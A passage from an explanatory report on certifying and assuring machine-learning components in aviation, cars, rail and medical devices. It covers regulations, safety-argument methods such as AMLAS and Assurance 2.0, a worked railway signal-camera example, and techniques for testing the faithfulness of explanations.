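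The FAA's Overarching Properties initiative, which works on property-based certification, offers a more general way to decide what an applicant must show. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) lists its three properties as intent (the defined functions are the right ones and complete), correctness (the implementation performs them under foreseeable operating conditions) and innocuousness, or innocuity (anything extra does no unacceptable harm).

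For a learned component, intent is hard to show because the specification is missing, and correctness requires someone to describe the foreseeable conditions. Innocuity is hard to show because the same weights that produce the wanted behaviour may also produce unwanted behaviour, so the applicant has to look for extra behaviour instead of extra code.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a model can remain a "black box" if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification requires explainability, and they apply the same reasoning to robustness. The safety assessment identifies what could go wrong and derives requirements that keep the risk acceptable. If it finds that a pilot must recognise and reject bad advice, the pilot needs some basis for doing so, which the component may need to supply. But if an independent mechanism blocks every dangerous output before it has any effect,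 the assessment may produce no requirement that depends on anyone understanding the model.

This approach is reasonable and spares a team from producing explanations that nobody uses, but it depends on a complete safety assessment. An assessment of hazards in flight can easily overlook the needs of the investigator who later has to find out why the component failed. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects the approach for safety-critical uses. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for those uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

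EASA's guidance is less permissive of black-box models than the US initiative, because it expects some explainability from every safety-related AI application. The authority therefore requires explainability even if the applicant's hazard analysis does not. The two approaches still overlap, since EASA asks only for an appropriate degree of explainability and accepts other safety measures when insight into the model is limited. A team that wants to omit explanations should be able to show the assessor that none of its safety measures relies on a person understanding an output.

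### Road vehicles

For cars, the main text on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places it among the emerging standards that extend safety arguments to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is voluntary, and ISO can issue one faster than a full international standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI element from the behaviour the vehicle needs, then gather evidence for an assurance argument. The guidance covers data, architecture, testing and measures in operation. As with the Overarching Properties, engineers have to justify explainability or monitorability by what the function needs, and the specification sets no universal score for when a pedestrian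 detector is explainable enough.

The binding rules for vehicles are more numerical, but they mostly concern the system around the model. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers time to respond to a takeover request by ordinarily requiring the car to wait at least ten seconds before it begins its emergency stopping procedure. The car must also record events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. If a monitor warns too late to allow those ten seconds, the car cannot do what the regulation calls for. The ten-second minimum therefore becomes a requirement on the machine-learning component's warning signals, even though the regulation does not mention machine learning in that connection.

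US rules on crash recorders are another example. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, proposed delaying compliance with a December 2024 rule until September 2028. The rule lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two samples a second to ten. It applies to vehicles that have such a recorder, whether or not they contain any AI. The rule will help investigators reconstruct speed and braking, but a vehicle can comply without storing anything about what its perception model detected.

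### Functional safety and rail

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, in factories as well as vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers the use of AI in functional safety. It contains no requirements to comply with, but its classification helps a team decide when it needs property claims.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to Class I technology. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify desirable properties and ways to achieve them. For Class III, they cannot. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from a direct role in a safety function down to no influence on safety. Property claims matter most for Class II technology with a direct role, a category that would include many neural networks. The report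 treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several risk factors and sets no threshold for it.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a team should check each part's status before citing it. ISO/IEC (2025) also issued TS 6254, a voluntary specification on explainability that auditors can use to judge whether explanations are sufficient for a given purpose.

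Rail relies mainly on general safety rules. A 2013 EU regulation on risk assessment requires anyone making a significant change to the railway to identify the hazards, record how they control them, and submit the work to an independent assessment body. This gives auditability a legal basis whether or not the system uses machine learning. If a technical system's failure could directly cause an accident affecting many people, its designers may also have to show that such failures occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. A camera-based obstacle detector will not meet that target on its own, so its makers need other safeguards and probably a strong claim of monitorability.

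The rail software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, gives unusual weight to proof. It "highly recommends" formal proof at the two highest safety levels, so a team that uses something else must justify the choice. The standard was written for conventional programs. It also marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for safety-related software, but that entry concerns programs that use AI to correct faults, and an assessor should not read it as a ban on learned perception.

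### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system suited to "actively and systematically gathering, recording and analysing relevant data" on a device throughout its life, and to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last one. These duties support monitoring and audit, but the regulation does not require a model to be explainable. The AI Act's Article 13 would add a duty to make outputs interpretable. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the group of products that the Act reaches only indirectly, so manufacturers need to check whether the Act applies to them directly.

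Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten voluntary guiding principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. These include giving users clear information, considering how well the human and the AI perform together, and monitoring deployed models. The principle on human-AI performance suggests judging explainability by whether clinicians make better decisions with the system, which is a better test than whether the system provides an explanation.

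England's National Health Service requires manufacturers of health software to produce a safety case and a hazard log under its clinical safety standards. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) finds that explainability has so far played a limited and "largely conceptual" part in this process, and proposes building it in. The paper's definition of explainability demands more than Article 13 does, because the model's reasoning should be observable so that clinicians and regulators understand why it made a prediction. A manufacturer could therefore meet the wording of Article 13 without giving a hospital the reasons it expects.

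### Requirements by rule

| Rule | Property | Wording or content | Status in December 2026 | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Monitorability, auditability | "automatic recording of events (logs)" | Law; applies to regulated products from August 2028, directly or through sector rules | Logging functions and technical documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Explainability | Deployers can "interpret a system's output" | As above | Instructions for use; design evidence that outputs are interpretable |
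| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Monitorability | People can notice anomalies and intervene | As above | Oversight measures suited to the risk |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Explainability, monitorability, auditability | Suitable detail and timing; "measurable performance indicators"; "traceable records" | Proposed | Justified explanations, applicant's own indicators, records |
| EASA concept paper | Same three; proof optional | "understandable, reliable, and relevant information"; "quantifiable generalization bounds" | Guidance; Issue 3 proposed; can bind a project through special conditions | Tests, theoretical bounds, development records; formal methods under study |
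| ED-324/ARP6983 | Mainly performance and auditability | "performance at thresholds and error acceptance" | Draft of a voluntary standard | Results against system-level thresholds; process records |
| Overarching Properties | None of the four by name | Intent, correctness, innocuity | FAA initiative, not a rule | Case-specific argument |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whichever the vehicle's function needs | Safety requirements for AI elements and an assurance argument | Voluntary | Data, design, test and operational evidence |
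| UN lane-keeping regulation | Monitorability, auditability | Ten seconds for takeover in ordinary cases; event recording | Binding where countries apply it | Tests and documentation for type approval |
| US crash-recorder rule | Auditability after a crash | 20 seconds of data at ten samples a second | Final rule; regulator proposed delay to September 2028 | Recorder performance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Explainability as a risk factor | Three classes of AI technology | Informative only; successor in draft in 2025 | None prescribed |
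| EU rail risk regulation | Auditability | Hazard record and independent assessment | Binding | Risk analysis, including failure rates where needed |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Monitorability, auditability | Data gathering throughout the device's life | Binding | Surveillance data and technical documentation |
| Good machine learning practice | Explainability, monitorability | Clear user information; monitoring of deployed models | Voluntary | Evidence of human-AI performance; monitoring results |
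| NHS clinical safety standards | Auditability | Safety case and hazard log | Mandatory in England | Clinical risk analysis and supporting records |

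## Placing a property claim in the safety argument

A rule may require a manufacturer to explain or monitor its component's outputs, but the manufacturer still has to decide what the resulting claim contributes to the safety argument. The claim may describe something that prevents accidents, a reason to believe another claim, or a way to put things right after an accident. An assessor needs to know which, because each requires different evidence.

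### What a property claim contributes

Some property claims describe something that reduces risk directly. If a monitor detects that a camera image is unusable and triggers the brakes, it prevents some collisions. The evidence has to show that the monitor detects the problem in time and that the brakes then respond.

Other property claims raise confidence in a different claim. Suppose a tumour detector makes few errors in tests, but explanations of its outputs show that it relies on a label that one hospital prints on its scans. The explanations have not changed the detector's behaviour, but the developers now know that the low error rate may not hold in other hospitals. If the explanations had shown that the detector relied on the tissue, the developers would have had somewhat more reason to trust the test result. An explainability claim used this way needs evidence that the explanations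 would expose a wrong cue if the model relied on one.

The claimed property can also make later correction possible. After a crash, investigators can use the records of training and testing to look for the cause, and the manufacturer can then fix its other vehicles. The records do not protect the people in the first crash, so they cannot replace a missing safeguard.

One property can contribute to a safety argument in several ways. A radiologist who overrules a wrong diagnosis after seeing an explanation reduces risk directly, while a developer may use the same explanation only to check a test result. In its objectives for autonomous systems, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) draws a related distinction between preventing faults, which typically depends on the computation itself, and tolerating them, which depends on the architecture around it. Proofs help mainly with prevention and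 monitors with tolerance. A trained model will make some errors however well its developers work, so an argument about prevention alone is incomplete for most demanding uses.

### Why none of the four properties amounts to safety

A component can have any of the four properties and still be dangerous, as these invented cases show:

- **Explainable but unsafe.** A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple questions, so anyone can explain the output by listing the questions and answers. If the tree controls a drug pump and contains the rule "if the patient's weight is missing, assume 80 kg", every nurse can read the rule, and a child can still receive an adult's dose.
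- **Monitorable but unsafe.** A driver-assistance system gives a clear warning fifteen seconds before every failure, but it also gives two hundred false warnings a day. The driver stops listening.
- **Auditable but unsafe.** The maker's records are complete, and they show that its detector missed one cyclist in fifty at dusk and that the maker sold it anyway.
- **Provable but unsafe.** A model answers "clear" to every image. A mathematician can prove that no change in brightness will ever alter its answer.

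Combining properties does not solve the problem, because the model that always answers "clear" is also easy to explain, and its maker could document its development perfectly.

Proof is the property that people most easily mistake for safety. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who says that mathematics can show at most that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification is useful is, in his words, "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

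Delseny and colleagues settled for intermediate properties because tracing a design fault's effect on the safety of the whole system proved "intractable in practice". They could analyse how a poor choice, such as setting all of a network's weights to zero before training, affects robustness, but not whether it would lead to an accident. The safety argument for a particular system therefore has to show how the property affects that system's safety.

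Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for a UK defence laboratory, suggest starting by replacing the claim that a component has a property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. The argument also needs a side-claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, so that meeting them amounts to having the property. For the drug pump, "the controller is monitorable" might become "the controller reports a missing weight, a blocked line and an unusual dose within one second". The side-claim would be that those three reports cover every kind of trouble a nurse needs to know about. The requirements are easy to test, so an assessor will probably learn more by challenging the side-claim.

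### Where the properties enter AMLAS

The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), starts with the hazards of the whole system and works down to the evidence about one component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* with a car's camera that has to recognise stop signs. AMLAS is mainly for supervised models that finish training before they enter service.

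AMLAS has six stages. At each stage, the team carries out set activities and uses the results to fill in a template for part of the argument. Each of the four properties has a place in the method, although none is a heading in it.

1. **Scoping.** The team works out which of the system's safety requirements the component must satisfy. The stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If a conventional backup or a human shares the task, the component's requirements can be lighter. The need for explainability or monitorability often first appears here, for example when a clinician is supposed to catch a screening system's errors.
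2. **Requirements.** The team translates these requirements into a form that suits a model, covering at least performance and robustness. In the example, the three figures become a single minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones. The detector must reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to signs. Provability depends on this stage, because a team can prove only what it can state mathematically.
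3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and logs how it did so. This log supports auditability. The example uses German images for a car that will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that do not occur on British roads, and an assessor will want to see that it did.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose and train a model and record the reasons for their choices, which adds to the audit trail. Explainability may influence the choice of model. AMLAS mentions interpretability among the practical qualities that developers weigh alongside safety, but does not demand a claim about it.
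5. **Verification.** The team tests the model on data that the developers have not used, and keeps this work independent of development. It may also add formal proofs, and this is where a claim of provability gets its evidence. The template then requires two supporting claims, one that the mathematical model adequately represents the real component and its environment, and one that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement.
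6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test it on the real hardware, and set up monitoring to detect when the assumptions made during development no longer hold. Claims of monitorability belong mainly here.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to a fallback. Offline monitoring looks for changes that call the requirements themselves into question. For example, when a hospital used an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer, staff found that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had missed. The team then returned to the hazard analysis that underlies the first stage.

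Claims about different properties can also depend on each other. In the stop-sign example, the team uses a verification tool to find how much simulated fog the detector tolerates. An illustrative graph shows the score falling below 0.90 once the fog passes a level of 0.5. The team can argue that the detector is robust if the fog never exceeds that level in normal operation. But a car on the road may meet thicker fog, so the robustness argument also depends on how well the system can detect that the fog has exceeded the limit.

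AMLAS assumes that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements, and its template makes this assumption explicit. If they overlooked a hazard, a team can complete all six stages without finding it. Researchers have applied the method to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. The sepsis team found the scope and the safety requirements hardest to settle, and needed clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work on them together. Paterson and colleagues treat these projects as some evidence that the method can be applied in different industries, which is weaker than evidence that it makes systems safer.

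### An example from the railway

In a hypothetical example, a train runs on a branch line with a speed limit of 40 km/h. A camera and a neural network read each signal and report to the brake control whether it shows red or "proceed". An onboard map lists the position of every signal, and the brake control treats each one as red until it receives a "proceed" report. If the camera detects nothing, the train stops. The most dangerous error the camera and network can still make is to report "proceed" when the signal is red.

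The braking distance determines how much time there is to catch that error. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a train that slows by 0.6 metres per second every second needs 11.1² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 103 metres to stop. A two-second delay before the brakes take hold adds 22 metres, so the brake control must act at least 125 metres before the signal. If the camera can first read the signal from 200 metres away, that leaves 75 metres, or a little under seven seconds, to catch the error.

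The relevant part of the safety argument might look like this:

- **Hazard:** The train passes a red signal and collides with another train.
  - **Safety requirement:** The train stops before every red signal on its route.
    - **Component requirement:** Between 200 and 125 metres from a red signal, the component reports "proceed" no more often than the safety assessment allows.
      - **Performance claim:** Tests on independent images from the line show that the component meets this limit. *Reason:* this is the most direct evidence for the requirement.
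      - **Explainability claim:** From the image regions that the component highlights, its developers can tell whether it is reading the lamps of the correct signal. *Reason:* if one signal was green in nearly all the training images, the model may have learned to recognise the bridge behind it, and tests with similar images would not reveal this.
      - **Monitorability claim:** When fog, dirt or glare makes a reading unreliable, the component's confidence signal allows a separate monitor to discard the reading before the train is 125 metres from the signal. *Reason:* some errors will remain after training, and once the monitor discards a reading, the brake control treats the signal as red.
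      - **Auditability claim:** From the maker's records, an independent investigator can establish which version of the model a train carried and how the maker trained and tested it on each type of signal. *Reason:* if a train passes a red signal, the operator must find out quickly whether its other trains have the same fault.
      - **Provability claim:** For each of 2,000 reference images of red signals, a proof establishes that no overall change in brightness of up to 20 per cent makes the model report "proceed". *Reason:* brightness varies continuously, and tests can try only some of the possible values.

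Only the monitorability claim describes a mechanism that stops trains. The explainability and provability claims give the assessor more reason to believe the performance claim, and the auditability claim helps the operator after a failure. Without the performance claim, the other four would do little to show that the component meets its requirement, because the team could in principle support all four for a model that misreads one red signal in ten.

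Every discarded reading slows or stops the train. If this happens several times a day, staff will look for ways to switch the monitor off, so the full safety argument would need a claim about false alarms as well as the monitorability claim.

### Context, evidence and inference

A safety argument can look complete and still fail in one of three places. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines each, building on earlier work by Hawkins and others.

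- **Context** is the background that the argument takes as given, such as the description of the operating domain. It fails if the description is wrong or incomplete.
- **Evidence** fails if the tests or analyses are unsound or do not support the claim that they are attached to.
- **Inference** is the step from the supporting claims to the claim above them. It fails if the supporting claims could all be true and the claim above them false.

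Burton and Herd want the author to give grounds for believing every important point of each kind, identify the remaining uncertainty, and show that this uncertainty is too small to cause concern. They keep these confidence arguments separate so that the main argument stays readable.

One of their examples is a pedestrian detector with a monitor that flags images unlike the training data. The context is weak because the monitor needs a definition of a normal image, and nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like. The evidence is weak because truly unusual images are rare, so testers may have to make artificial ones. The inference is uncertain because even a monitor that finds every unusual image will do little for safety if the detector makes most of its mistakes on images that look normal.

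This last weakness is easy to overlook, because a team can report excellent results for the monitor without addressing it. More tests of the monitor will not resolve it. Burton and Herd recommend experiments to measure how often unusual images actually cause errors and how often such images occur in operation.

They also warn against relying on statistical precision. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the team understood the environment well enough to choose a relevant sample. Whether they did is largely a matter of expert judgement, and arguments built on failure probabilities depend on the same judgement.

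Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if engineers understand the model well, even in a complicated environment, or if an opaque model has a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the model are all poorly understood, they think a convincing argument is not possible with the methods available in 2023. This is their reasoned opinion, not an experimental result, but designers can use it. A team that cannot make its neural network more understandable can still restrict where and how the system operates, as on the branch line, with its low speed limit and mapped signals.

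### How a reviewer records doubts

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think its support is inadequate. A video of the railway camera misreading a red signal would rebut the claim that it never misreads one. Finding that the test images came from another line would only undercut the claim, since it might still be true.

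In Bloomfield and Rushby's method for recording defeaters, a reviewer attaches a doubt to a particular point in the argument, even if it is only "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific defeater with its own small argument. If that argument succeeds, the defeater is sustained, and the team must normally change the safety argument or the system. A defeater shown to be false is refuted. The team can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but must show that the risk is insignificant.

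While a defeater is open or sustained, the claim it affects normally counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. These claims do not count as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

For the railway camera, part of the record might read as follows.

| Doubt | Where it applies | What the investigation found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map may omit temporary signals | Context: the map lists every signal | Track workers put up two signals last year before anyone updated the map | Sustained; the operator must now update the map before a signal enters use |
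| The team tested the monitor only in artificial fog | Evidence for the monitorability claim | Tests on forty foggy mornings gave the same results | Refuted |
| The camera may read a neighbouring track's signal with high confidence | Inference from the monitorability claim to the component requirement | The monitor accepts these readings because the images are clear | Sustained; designers add a check of the signal's position against the map |
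| The proof tool ran out of time on 3 of the 2,000 images | Evidence for the provability claim | Dense tests around the three images found no errors | Accepted as a residual doubt |

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that teams keep refuted defeaters on file, where a later assessor with the same doubt can find the answer. Searching for defeaters also helps developers resist confirmation bias. The record of sustained defeaters is just as useful. In the railway example, it shows why the system checks the signal's position, which an engineer trying to simplify the software might otherwise think unnecessary.

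Because small doubts can add up, Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by severity and accept a minor one only if the total stays manageable. They give the example of warnings that a human has to review because a tool could not settle them: "10 might be OK, but not 100". Similarly, three unfinished proofs out of 2,000 may be tolerable, but 300 would undermine the claim.

A team can turn the record into a score, but the score depends on how hard people looked for problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, which gives the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. The table above would score three out of four, since the team accepted the last doubt without resolving it. It would get the same score if the reviewer had missed the neighbouring track and had raised and settled a trivial doubt instead. The measure also does not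 define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

### Assurance 2.0

This treatment of defeaters is part of Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed. They want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are. They also want the whole argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

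The method also requires authors to separate what they measured from what they conclude. For the railway camera, the measurement is that the highlighted region covered the correct signal in 97 of 100 images. The conclusion that the model relies on the correct signal follows only if the highlighting faithfully reflects how the model works. Writing the measurement and the conclusion as separate claims exposes that assumption and gives a reviewer an obvious place to attach a defeater.

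*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 29 December 2025), their latest statement of the method, sets a fixed order for the assessment. The assessor checks the logic and the evidence, then examines the defeaters, and only then considers quantifying the confidence that remains. Before that last step, every defeater must be defeated or accepted as a residual doubt with negligible risk.

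They have also withdrawn their general recommendation of two earlier ways to calculate that number, which were multiplying the confidence in the supporting claims and adding up the doubts. If an argument depends on ten claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplication gives about 60 per cent and adding the doubts gives 50. Deleting one claim and its evidence raises the multiplication result to 63 per cent, so a weaker argument gets a better score. The logical check should expose the gap left by the deletion, which is one reason to do that check first.

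The replacement method takes account of why an argument has several supporting claims. Some cover different circumstances, such as day and night, and the argument needs them all. Others address the same concern in different ways, as a test and a proof might, and together they can justify more confidence than either alone. Graydon and Holloway had obtained implausible results from a dozen earlier proposals by varying the proposals' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method avoids these results. The new figures are still subjective judgements. They can help a team decide where more evidence would be worth gathering, but they cannot make up for a logical gap in the argument.

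Such a strict method is hard to apply to machine learning. In their 2024 paper, which deals mainly with conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and engineers rarely have that for a large neural network. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) nevertheless applies the method to the most advanced general-purpose models. Designers of a system like the railway camera can meet more of the requirement for understanding by moving safety-critical decisions out of the network. Engineers can fully understand a brake control that treats every unread signal as red, and a rule that rejects any reading from the wrong position, even if they never fully understand the network that reads the signals.

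## Supporting a claim of explainability

The explainability claim for the railway camera was aimed at its developers, who had to find out before the train entered service whether the model was reading the right lamps. A driver would want to know something different, and so would an investigator after a collision. Anyone making such a claim therefore has to decide who the explanation is for before choosing a technique or collecting evidence.

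### Who needs the explanation, and when

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) gives two safety reasons for wanting explanations, which are to find out what went wrong after a harmful decision and to prevent the next one. It also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the behaviour of the whole model.

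| Audience | When | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a clinician or pilot | In use, before the decision takes effect | Should I accept this output? | Local, and short enough for the time available |
| Engineer | During development | What does the model rely on, and where will it fail? | Global, with local explanations of particular errors |
| Assessor | Before approval | Is the developers' account of the model right? | Global, with tests of its accuracy |
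| Investigator | After an accident | Why did the model produce this output on this occasion? | Local, and reproducible from stored data |

EASA distinguishes operational from development explainability in roughly the same way. A driver with a few seconds to react cannot study a heat map, but an investigator can, provided the railway kept the camera image and the version of the model that processed it. If the manufacturer has retrained the model since the accident, an explanation of the new version may identify the wrong cause.

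### The York argument pattern

Ward and Habli, who worked at the University of York, turned these questions into a reusable argument. They use "interpretable" as the general word. It covers transparent models, which are simple enough for people to follow, and opaque models that people examine with separate techniques after training ("post hoc" explanation). The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three claims support it:

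- **Right method.** The technique provides the type of explanation that the top claim promises, and the explanation is faithful enough, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model works.
- **Right context.** People get the explanation at the right time, in the right setting, and they are the right audience. A clinician may need one beside every diagnosis, whereas a self-driving car may need to supply one only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can produce in their laboratory does nothing for a doctor in the clinic.
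- **Right format.** The audience can understand the explanation in the form in which they receive it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network converts a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another converts the map into a diagnosis and a referral. They argue that the method is right because these two steps resemble the way clinicians already work, so clinicians can follow the system's logic even though nobody has interpreted either network. They also argue that the context is right because clinicians see the map in the clinic with every diagnosis, and that the format is right because clinicians already use such maps.

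This argument is partly convincing, because the second network works from the map, so a clinician who sees that the map is wrong has a good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician learns nothing about why. The argument also includes no test of whether clinicians notice wrong maps. An assessor could raise this as a defeater, and only an experiment would refute it. The time, setting and audience parts of the pattern are easy to support, because anyone can check who sees what on which screen, but faithfulness and format need experiments.

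### Models that people can read

The simplest way to support the claim about method is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In a decision tree, like the one in the drug-pump example, each path of questions ends at a leaf with a fixed output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. An additive model also adds up separate contributions, but it replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can rise with age up to 80 and then level off.

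A model's transparency depends on its size as well as its type. Under Ward and Habli's test, a model is transparent if a person could work out its output from the inputs in a reasonable time. A decision tree would pass this test with twelve leaves but not with ten thousand.

Readable models also make some safety checks easier, and Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put this advantage into mathematics. They compare a new model *f* with a reference model *f₀* that people already consider safe, such as a scoring rule that doctors have used for decades. The quantity they want is the maximum deviation,

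max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where *D* measures how far apart two outputs are and *C* is the set of all inputs that the model might conceivably meet. *C* includes cases that are very unlikely but possible, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

If both models are decision trees, a computer can find the exact maximum deviation by comparing leaves. Every input falls into one leaf of each tree, and the outputs are constant within a leaf, so it is enough to check each pair of leaves that some input in *C* could reach. For a new dosing tree with 40 leaves and an established one with 12, that is at most 480 comparisons, which cover every possible patient, including types absent from the training data. Wei and colleagues also have exact methods for linear and additive models. For large collections of trees they get only upper and lower bounds, and they leave methods designed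 for neural networks to later work. They warn against treating the maximum as a score to minimise, because the new model may differ from the old one by being better. A large deviation is therefore a reason to have an expert look at that kind of patient.

Such models suit tables of patient data, where each column has a meaning. Although a single pixel has no meaning on its own, designers can still make an image model partly readable. The model in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in small patches of a photograph and combines the evidence from them into a result. The boxes it draws around the patches with the strongest evidence therefore mark places that contributed to the output. It is less certain that the boxes help doctors, because only six ophthalmologists took part in the study and three of them co-wrote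 the paper.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution is the most common technique for explaining a model that nobody can understand directly. It gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. One widely used method divides the output among the inputs using a calculation from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two findings, A and B. Its output is 0.1 with neither finding, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The patient has both, so the method divides an increase of 0.8 between them. It adds the findings one at a time in every possible order and averages the increase in output from adding each finding.

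| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.3** |

In general, if v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set S, feature *i* out of *n* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

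The numbers always add up to the total increase, so they look complete, but they don't show how the findings interact. A second model, with outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, also gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. In that model, each finding adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, while in the original model each adds more when the other is present. A clinician who sees "A: 0.5" might conclude that without A the risk would be 0.4. That is true of the second model, but in the original the risk would be 0.3.

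The team also has to decide what "without A" means, because most models cannot run with an input missing. The software may substitute zero, an average value, or values from other patients. The choice changes v(S) and therefore the attribution, so the team should state in the safety argument which substitute it used.

For images, developers usually show attributions as a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most affected the output. Many methods calculate it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

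### Examples and concepts

Other techniques explain an output by example. They can show the training cases most similar to the new one, or estimate which training cases most influenced the result, which helps an engineer trace an error to mislabelled data. They can also produce a counterfactual, an altered input that would have received a different output, such as "the model would have rated this patient low-risk if their systolic pressure had been 130 instead of 150." People often want to know what would have changed the result, but usually many changes would have had the same effect, and someone has to choose which to show.

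Concept-based explanations use the vocabulary of the people who receive them. A concept-bottleneck model first estimates whether features that experts recognise are present, such as an irregular pigment pattern in a mole, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. If the model estimates that the pattern is present but a doctor can see that it is not, the doctor knows that the diagnosis has a faulty basis.

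This guarantee depends on the design. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier model of this family. Few images had expert annotations, so they gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the visual characteristics, and also trained the diagnosis output on unannotated images. This improved the model's diagnoses. But with separate outputs, a correct list of characteristics no longer proves that the diagnosis depended on them, so faithfulness has to be tested.

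### Testing faithfulness to the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a plausible heat map can be wrong about the model. Its first test replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change completely. Maps from some methods, such as simple gradients, did change. Maps from others, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They mostly traced the edges of objects in the image, which a viewer could easily mistake for evidence that the model was using the right features. The second test compared maps from networks trained on true labels with maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Both tests take little work, and an assessor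 can reasonably ask for them. A method must pass them to support a claim about what the model learned, though it may still be inaccurate.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers for the same output. *XAI-Units* (2025) discusses this "disagreement problem" and explains that it is hard to settle mainly because the true attribution is unknown for most models. Most quality measures therefore show only how one method compares with another.

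The measures disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite order:

- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs when someone alters the input. Lower is better.
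- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the model's score when it receives only the features that the explanation picks out. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when it receives everything except those features. Higher is better.

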